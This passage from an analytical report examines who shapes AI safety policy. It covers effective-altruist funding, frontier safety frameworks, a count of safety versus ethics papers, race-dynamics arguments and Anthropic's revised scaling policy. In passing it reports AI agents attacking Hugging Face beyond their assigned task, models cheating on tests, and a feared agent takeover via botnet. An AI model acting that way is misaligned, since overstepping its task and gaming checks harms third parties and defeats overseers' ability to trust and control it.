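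Prize competitions reward people for working on a funder's question. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, ran a contest for ideas that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), announcing the winners, reported 135 submissions. The prizes ranged from $25,000 to $50,000, and a separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for paying people to disagree with it, but someone who thought the timing and likelihood of catastrophe were the wrong questions had little to submit.

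Money also brought in people who had no interest in the community's ideas. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund to causes inspired by effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors treated the money as an ordinary grant, using it to buy time off teaching without looking into the project behind it. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, and Ahmed wondered whether the community would too, but she said that by 2024 it was bigger than ever. This suggests the community did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money, although other funders remained.

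Some of the money pays for congressional fellowships. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society and a critic of the movement, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on them, though he gave no source for the figure. Ahmed recalled seeing forum users suggest that people play down their links to effective altruism. A legislator who hears the same warning from a professor, a think tank and a fellow in her own office may think she has heard three independent opinions if she doesn't know that one funder supports them all.

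Mentors, prizes and shared assumptions are normal in any profession, including cancer research. It matters more whether outsiders can check the profession's results. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies its philanthropy. An outside health economist can check a deworming programme by counting infections before and after it. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether work on loss of control has prevented an extinction, so experts in that field depend much more on one another's judgement. This makes it especially important for them to disclose who pays them.

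### What triggers a company's safeguards

Frontier developers publish documents, usually under names such as "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy", that list capabilities they test their models for, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold for one of these capabilities, the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a delay.

Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control. Most don't require companies to act on discrimination. Under such a framework, a company could find that its model systematically disadvantages Black applicants for housing or jobs and have no obligation to address it.

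The list of triggers also influences which experts a company needs. Testing for weapons risks takes virologists and hackers. A company that doesn't test for harms from tenant screening doesn't need an expert on tenant screening to run the tests. OpenAI's safety committee has former cybersecurity and national security officials as advisers, as one would expect from such a list.

Silva and Oduro name two exceptions among the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases, though this falls short of a rule that stops a release. Cohere, a language model company, includes "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", with discriminatory outcomes among its examples. So a company can address discrimination in the same kind of document that covers nerve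 agents. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may face discrimination lawsuits, and this could explain the exceptions better than any story about the future.

There is a decent case for leaving discrimination out of the frameworks, because a threshold suits a danger that appears when models become capable enough, and discrimination doesn't work like that. One of Silva and Oduro's own examples is a health algorithm that under-referred Black patients, and it was nothing like a frontier model. Rules for hiring, lending and medicine may be a better tool, and the EU's AI Act classifies systems by area of use. But this defence holds only where governments regulate those uses and do not treat a company's "safety" framework as covering discrimination.

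### Counting safety and ethics papers

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether published research has the same limits. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were the whole of humanity. They derived three expectations from her work and stated what result would count against each. The first was that research on racial harm would be absent from the conferences where safety research appears. The second was that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models and seldom on evidence from people. The third was that researchers would describe racial harm as bias even when safety measures cause it.

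The study collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 69,290 had a usable abstract. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. The ethics and society conferences are small and published 2.5% of the papers.

A language model from the DeepSeek family classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It kept 8,374 papers as possible ethics or safety work. In a more detailed second pass, a related model confirmed 4,226 as ethics and 2,182 as safety, and recorded their methods and evidence, the harms they mention and how they treat race.

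Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total and reached 1,213 in 2025, the year safety overtook ethics. The sharpest rise in safety papers was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

Most safety papers are not directly about catastrophe. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of them. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro find this surprising in a field whose public case is about catastrophe. But they left out workshops, preprints and industry reports, where much of that work appears, which makes the result less surprising.

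Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Six mention it only as an attribute in a dataset, none makes it central, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race, and only three describe the racial harm in safety terms.

### What follows from the definitions

The class definitions nearly guarantee some of these results. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, including discrimination. They define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They classify a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics unless it studies the bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Each paper gets one label, so a paper that reports racism in a chatbot is usually classified as ethics, even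 if the researcher who wrote it considers it safety work.

| Measure | Safety papers | Ethics papers | How far the definitions produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% | Largely: ethics means research on such harms |
| Mention race | 0.4% | 10.5% | Partly: most work on bias goes to ethics |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% | Little, but the fields publish at different conferences |
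| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% | Little, with the same caution |
| Appear at an ethics conference | 2.9% | 34.2% | Little: the authors and organisers determine this |

The comparison between 11% and 78% is the least informative, because it depends on the class definitions and on a rule that catastrophic risk alone does not count as a harm to people. Under that rule, a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could count as not mentioning harm to people, though a pandemic would harm a great many. The variation within safety research is more useful. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people, compared with 46% of papers on auditing and third-party evaluation, so the low average for safety research partly reflects how many safety researchers work on interpretability.

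Silva and Oduro concede that the claim "race research is classified as ethics" is partly true by construction. They base their argument on three measures they consider independent of the label: how often safety papers discuss race, which words authors use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

How often safety papers discuss race depends partly on the labelling rule, which excludes most papers on racial bias from the safety class. The category for evaluating harm and trustworthiness partly avoids this problem because its definition includes biased and unfair outputs, but none of its 91 papers treats race as a substantial topic.

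The vocabulary measure is better, but it has two problems. The model that assessed each paper's vocabulary was given the paper's class in its instructions, which could have influenced its assessments. And "bias" is both an everyday word for racial harm and a typical term in ethics research, so it is hard to write about racism in AI without using ethics vocabulary.

Silva and Oduro's strongest evidence is on where papers appear, because how a paper is labelled doesn't affect which conference published it. The three ethics conferences published only 2.5% of all the papers, but 139 of the 254 race-focused ones (55%). Silva and Oduro coded race only in ethics and safety papers, so they will have missed some race-focused work in the other classes. But even if they missed 100 such papers, all at mainstream conferences, the ethics conferences would still have published 39% of the race-focused papers.

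That concentration may exist because authors submit to ethics conferences to reach their readers, or because reviewers elsewhere turned them down. A collection of accepted papers isn't enough to distinguish the two. There is a little testimony about reviewers from Metcalf, who told Hendrix that earlier reviewers of papers in a journal issue he co-edited had said something along the lines of "don't name power". He was describing critical work on the AI industry, which overlaps only partly with research on race, and he sympathized with the authors.

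The claim that safety overtook ethics is fragile too. The margin in 2025 was 69 papers, and it depends on the second pass, in which a model classified whether safety or ethics was a main concern of each paper. Silva and Oduro had another model repeat this classification on a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time, but both gave so many positive answers that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46, which is only moderate. However, when one of the researchers examined 34 disagreements on this point, she sided with the study's model in 29. Such errors could explain a lead of 69 papers, but the 38-fold growth in safety papers is far too large for them to explain.

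The finding about safety measures themselves holds up best against these objections. Silva and Oduro point to papers on detoxification, toxicity and hate-speech classifiers, and alignment training, from six conferences, which found that these measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. For example, a classifier can mistake a dialect for abuse and block or penalise people for the way they talk. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, although an engineer installing such a filter would surely want to know about it for safety reasons. Four of the six conferences were mainstream, so the engineer had a fair chance of coming across the work.

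None of this tests Silva and Oduro's larger explanation, which traces the omission of racism to the safety movement's intellectual roots in eugenics. Many of the papers they label as safety may come from people with no tie to that movement, since their definition includes interpretability work, even on toy models. The people who wrote those 2,182 papers overlap with the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, but nobody has shown by how much.

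### Why the two fields stay apart

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, define safety differently, to include robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on the papers that appeared in both. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but for only 27% of those they called safety. Scholars seem to agree fairly well on what counts as AI ethics, but much less on what counts as AI safety.

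In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. They find it appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. By that definition, a paper about a racist hiring tool is safety research, and most of the divide becomes a division of labour within one field.

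The division among people is clearer than the one among topics. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Researchers in the two communities are also farther apart in the wider co-author network, so results must pass through more people to get from one community to the other. If two fields of equal size paired up at random, about half of all collaborations would stay inside one field. A figure above half is unsurprising because people tend to write with colleagues who share their methods, but over 80% is high for two groups that both claim to protect people from AI.

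In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers why so little work in AI safety and ethics involves studying people. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued such studies more than they carried them out. Time was the greatest barrier, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by funding at 2.3. One interviewee had to abandon a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

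The time and money needed to study people explain much of safety researchers' preference for automated metrics, without any story about extinction, but they cannot explain all of it. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in how much time, money and access to participants held them back, yet in Silva and Oduro's count, ethics researchers studied people nearly ten times as often as safety researchers did. Bo and colleagues did find that technical researchers were more often unsure how to do research with participants, more inclined to use existing data and less likely to collaborate across disciplines than sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. The technical and sociotechnical groups do not match safety and ethics exactly, so the comparison is rough.

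The survey by Bo and colleagues also provides a small piece of direct evidence about definitions of danger. Participants rated methods for studying four risks, including skill erosion and human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers preferred methods involving people by 0.74 points on average, but this preference was 0.33 points smaller for future harms. The drop is partly reasonable, because researchers can't interview victims of a harm that hasn't happened. But it also means that people in a field that treats a future event as its main danger will probably see less need to talk to those who have already been harmed.

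Some of the barriers were social. A doctoral student described having to "shoehorn in" topics that an adviser focused on benchmarks did not value. A technical researcher avoided studies of people because colleagues "will think I am just here because I'm a woman". A governance researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research, so these complaints may be more common among them than in the wider field. In the survey, researchers rated career and publication pressures as fairly minor.

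*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists "Normalized Exclusion" among the traps in AI research and calls for more disciplines and communities to help set the field's goals. Another trap it describes helps explain how leaving people out could come to seem normal. Researchers "presume value-neutrality" when they present a goal as purely technical although it contains political or ethical choices. For instance, OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the measure of success. If a goal sounds technical, only technical people seem qualified to set it. The paper is about AGI, but the same reasoning applies to a threshold for catastrophe, because someone has to choose which losses count and how large they must be.

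Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also give a scientific reason for including more people. For decades, most AI researchers neglected deep learning, partly because of gatekeeping against unpopular approaches, while industry invested in expert systems. They take this as a warning against letting one agenda crowd out the rest. The example also supports the people they criticise, since researchers who worried about extinction were once outsiders too. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. A separate community can keep a neglected idea alive, but its insularity becomes a bigger problem once governments and companies act on its advice.

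### The case for specialists

Defenders of the field can reply that safety papers leave out race because they specialise in other harms, and that specialising is different from excluding people. A cardiologist who never mentions skin cancer is not hostile to people who have it. Someone has to judge whether a model's answer would really help a person make a pathogen, and few people can. Some of that work also has to be done in private, because a published list of a model's most dangerous answers would itself be dangerous.

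*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives another reason why the work needs its own methods. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when a user tries to make it or the system behaves differently under test. A system with a 99.9% success rate still fails a thousand times in a million requests, and one of those failures could be catastrophic. A survey of users' experiences is unlikely to reveal a failure that rare.

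Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the two fields share concerns about opaque models and human oversight, and one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". Letting a person override a system can protect both a patient it has misjudged and the public it might endanger.

The reply answers anyone who expects every safety paper to discuss racism, but it is a much weaker defence of leaving specialists to judge their own work. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Ten papers are very few, and Navaie coded them alone, but even the top of his 95% confidence interval puts the share of papers citing such a check at only about 28%. If safety claims need stronger evidence than claims in ordinary AI research,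 as he argues, they need more outside checking than they appear to get.

The cardiology comparison also fails to account for power. Cardiologists do not decide what counts as illness for the whole hospital, but a frontier developer's safety framework helps determine which models it releases to everyone, including people whose problems its specialists do not study. Specialisation excludes these people when they have nowhere else to take their complaints, or when the body that hears the complaints cannot change anything.

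Even perfect specialists could not settle some questions. Suppose a new filter blocks more requests for weapons advice but also flags more harmless messages in African American English as abuse. A biologist can estimate how much danger the filter removes, and a linguist can measure how often it wrongly flags the dialect. Neither biology nor linguistics can settle how many people it is acceptable to block wrongly in exchange for the added safety. At present, the company that installs the filter usually decides.

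## How urgency, rivalry and promised benefits justify decisions by a few

AI developers rarely claim a right to decide how much danger other people should live with. More often they argue that nobody else could decide in time. The argument seldom appears whole, but its parts recur in executives' essays, company policies and official statements:

1. AI powerful enough to settle the world's future is near.
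2. Nobody could undo a serious mistake with it.
3. If careful developers slow down, a less careful rival will get there first.
4. Wide public deliberation takes longer than the time left.
5. Therefore the people already at the frontier must decide.

Each of the four premises is partly true. But even if all four were completely true, the conclusion would follow only if nobody could have prepared a faster way for outsiders to take part.

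### How near and how final

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help (quoted in Lockwood). By the autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Other forecasts are much later than Amodei's. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put that date at 2060. Part of the gap with Amodei comes from definitions, because an AI could build its successor and still be worse than people at many things. The 2023 answers are also old by now, and the 13-year shift between the two surveys is a reason not to rely heavily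 on either date.

Someone acting on such forecasts needs probabilities more than a date. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that decisive AI arrives within two years. A one-year public process would then finish in time in at least 70% of cases, and skipping it would sacrifice public participation in all of those cases to guard against the rest. She could instead let a small group make provisional decisions while the public process runs. The nearness of powerful AI can therefore justify an interim arrangement, but making that arrangement permanent requires a further reason.

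The claim that mistakes cannot be undone is clearly true of extinction. It is also true of smaller events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall a copied file. Other mistakes are easier to correct. For example, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

But irreversibility is usually a reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open when people expect to learn more "option value", and it is greatest when one of the choices is final. A developer who wants to go ahead quickly therefore cannot justify this by the danger alone, and must also argue that somebody worse will go ahead anyway.

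### The careless rival

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an early critique of this claim, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, in 2018. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of racing and of somebody winning. They thought the talk alone could do harm. Deciding what AI should be for takes long and inclusive discussion, which is difficult among people who believe the other side winning would be a disaster. The talk can also persuade a rival to start racing.

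Later work questioned whether the race existed as people described it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, though he still feared that countries would cut corners on testing. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) and disputed the popular view that the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence.

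In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a race to build AI could erode safety. In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and it then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety slows a team down, so a team that fears losing will give some of it up. Adding teams or making them more hostile to one another raises the danger. Letting teams know how capable the others are can also raise it, so openness between rivals does not always help.

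A simpler calculation can test whether a careful company should hurry. Suppose that whoever finishes first determines the risk to everyone. If the careful company hurries, it has a 70% chance of finishing first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. The risk is 20% if its rival finishes first, so the total risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. If the careful company slows down, it halves its own risk to 5%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 40%. The total risk is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, so hurrying is slightly safer in this example.

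If the rival notices and hurries too, raising its risk from 20% to 25%, the total becomes 14.5%, and slowing down would have been safer. No one has real values for these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative.

 The choice between hurrying and slowing down turns on differences of a few percentage points and on how a competitor reacts.

Amodei concedes part of this in the second part of his essay, where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws other companies into a race for safety and a race for superintelligence at the same time. A careful company can also become more like a reckless rival if it drops safeguards to keep up.

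The rivalry looks different from China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the United States its lead. If he is right, American companies have more time to consult people than the story of a race implies.

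### How long deliberation takes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations, are slower than a board meeting. Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends between January and May 2020. Ireland's assembly considered abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. France's climate convention ran from October 2019 to June 2020.

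These meetings took roughly four to nine months, and recruiting members and acting on their advice adds more time. Irish voters changed their constitution in May 2018, a year and a half after the assembly began discussing abortion. If decisive AI is one or two years away, an assembly could report in time, but a constitutional amendment might come too late. An assembly can't help when a company finds a dangerous fault and must respond immediately.

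Other institutions deal with this problem by settling authority and general rules in advance. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next day, the European regulator on 12 March and the American one on 13 March. Few people took part in those decisions, but they worked for public bodies whose legal powers predated the crash. Boeing knew the aircraft better than anyone and was still expressing full confidence in it. The American regulator had worked closely with Boeing and acted last, so a standing body is not necessarily independent.

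Public deliberation can also have a standing body. Since 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council that chooses subjects for citizens' assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. A similar council for AI could decide in advance how many harmless messages a safety filter may block, or which test results should stop a release. A small group could then apply those rules quickly.

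The need for speed does not mean that frontier developers must decide. A small group can act fast under authority that other people gave it, and the group need not work for the company whose product it is judging. If powerful AI is near, that is a reason to set up such a body now, even if time seems short. People have been calling AI urgent since at least 2023, and an assembly that began then would have reported by now.

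### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, shows how the claim about rivals can change a company's commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy of September 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures kept the risks acceptable.

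Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic would not train or deploy the model | Anthropic makes no promise to stop, but publishes Risk Reports that explain its decisions |
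| Security against theft by states | Anthropic would have to provide it at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own under an escape clause | Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone gets a worse result than all of them could get together. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

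That admission weakens any defence of the decision based on urgency. Anthropic was preparing for a future problem, 29 months after it first published the policy, so it had time to ask people outside the company whether they would rather it kept the pledge. The collective action problem also supports a different remedy. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably to have third parties govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that on this logic the company should push harder for regulation.

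Some of Anthropic's other reasons are better because they do not depend on a rival. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had approached its danger thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave a company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to pause.

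Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not keep, and they note that the company did not lower any existing protections. The pledge was also never as firm as it sounded because, as they point out, it had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second broadened this to cover a competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

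Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the company had made a commitment it could not back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Karnofsky's admission.

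The change gave people outside the company more information but less leverage. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which the public would otherwise know little about. But outsiders can no longer point to a public promise and demand that the company stop, so that decision now rests more openly on the company's own judgement. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new policy has to happen before a release. The company can still choose to stop, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in version 3.1 that April, and it chose to delay training in November.

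### Winning as official policy

US officials have used the story of an AI race to argue against any slowdown. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Austin, Trump also threatened companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development.

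Here the administration uses the race story to take the decision about whether to slow down away from frontier developers. If a company believes its next model is unsafe and the president threatens to prosecute it for slowing down, its superior knowledge of the model gives it little say. Austin argues that even after signing a voluntary accord with the companies, the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and still use antitrust law against the cooperation it doesn't. This is an interpretation, but a company's lawyers would have to take it seriously.

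In political science, "securitisation" means using danger to move a decision out of ordinary politics. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes a process in which a speaker presents something as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and leaders gain room to break the normal rules. The audience's acceptance is essential, so a president who declares an AI race has not securitised AI if Congress, the courts and the public continue to treat it as an ordinary subject.

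An essay in New Humanist raises a similar worry about fear of superintelligence, warning that frightened democracies may reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It argues that laws on AI should be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It credits the EU's AI Act for having been voted on by elected representatives and for including a right to complain, but faults it for lacking firm expiry dates that would force lawmakers to reconsider it.

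Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. The US Congress authorised military force within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set no expiry date. More than a decade later, presidents were using that authorisation against Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. An AI agency with power to seize models or monitor computing centres could last in the same way.

But in the United States in 2026, the clearest threat of exceptional state power came from a president who wanted AI companies to go faster. Fear of losing to a rival can be as good an excuse for such power as fear of extinction. The remedies New Humanist recommends would suit both cases.

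### Accepting "some bad things"

Promised benefits can also help justify decisions by a few. In an interview Politico published on 4 October 2026, Altman distinguished OpenAI from stricter advocates of AI safety by saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) collected angry reactions. One pollster complained that Altman had not specified which bad things he meant.

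Globes' *סם אלטמן*, a report in Hebrew, lists fraud, misuse of the technology and computer break-ins as Altman's examples of the "bad things" he says the world should accept. It says he distinguished these from "truly catastrophic" outcomes, above all a serious loss of human control. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*, also describes him as refusing to accept catastrophic risks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* interprets him as doubting that such risks are real, which seems to be a misreading.

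Altman argues partly against rule by a few. He disagrees with people who want "a single lab in San Francisco" to hold the technology and hand out its benefits. He would rather put AI into many people's hands and let society learn to cope, and he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than bad. His worry about strict control is reasonable, since a small group that decides who may use a powerful system has a great deal of power over everyone else.

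But using a product is different from deciding how safe it must be. Societies accept road deaths in return for the benefits of driving, but legislatures set speed limits and courts can make careless manufacturers pay damages. Altman's total also leaves out who gains and who loses. If AI saves a million office workers an hour a week and helps a criminal empty a pensioner's bank account, the total may be positive even though the pensioner loses the money and other people get the benefit.

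Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to a slowdown, and they might answer differently if the question named a particular medicine that would arrive later. Even so, the poll doesn't support the idea that the public has already accepted Altman's bargain.

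### The same urgency as a reason to slow down

Amodei starts from much the same premises but reaches a different conclusion about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he is alarmed that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their assigned task. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend).

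He says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models are useful subjects. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it does not apply to building institutions. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to set up a licensing body or a citizens' assembly without needing more capable models.

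He names who would take part in each of his three steps. In the first, frontier companies give third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, access similar to employees'. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would prevent such agreements. In the third, the United States and other democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

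The public is absent from all three steps. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But he assigns no body to organise that deliberation, and a say in how people use a technology is narrower than a say in whether a company builds it. Elected governments represent the public to some extent in the second and third steps, so the plan is more democratic than one that leaves everything to companies.

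The plan also uses urgency as a reason for companies to act first. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time", Amodei writes, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a body to do this, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the brokers' body, but no agency oversees the AI companies' version.

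The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the slowdown is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he criticizes the 14 days that Anthropic will wait before using a new model to improve future ones. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, well short of a year. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would come to between 360 and 540 days over six generations, close to his "extra year or two". Amodei's larger aim therefore depends on legislation.

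Other writers use the same sense of urgency to argue for public participation. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* argues that the public must have a say because its information feeds the algorithms. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a plan to include the public, in response to technology leaders who keep saying that "we" must decide AI's future. If choices made in the next few years will be hard to reverse, people who miss those years may not get another chance to take part. A short deadline is therefore at least as good a reason to invite people early as to leave them out.

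### What developers know and who waits

The developers' best reply has two parts. They know things about their models that nobody else knows, and delay has victims too.

An engineer who has watched a model cheat on hundreds of tests will notice things that a legislator would miss. But AI companies keep much of this knowledge private, and they could share more of it with regulators and outside evaluators. Their knowledge is also incomplete. Anthropic, for example, writes that the science of evaluating models is not advanced enough to show definitively whether a model has crossed the company's own thresholds.

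The victims of delay are just as real. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so if AI would cure it completely, a year's delay could lead to up to 10 million more deaths, though a cure would take time to reach everyone. Critics who assume that delay does no harm are ignoring these people.

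Ten million deaths from a year's delay would be 0.125% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. New Humanist reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. If the risk of extinction were 10%, removing one-eightieth of it would offset the deaths from delay. The comparison is rough, because a catastrophe for civilisation need not kill everyone. And a delay that merely let a careless rival catch up might save nobody.

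People can accept every number in that calculation and still disagree about what to do. A woman with a year to live may want the fastest possible progress, while her healthy granddaughter may prefer to wait. A developer can tell them what its models can do, but it has no special knowledge of whose life should be put at risk.

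## Who was invited to summits, consultations and agreements

Guest lists, signatures and drafting records show who took part in decisions about AI safety. They are good evidence of whether hosts with different fears invite different people, but weaker evidence of whether the guests had any power.

### Four summits

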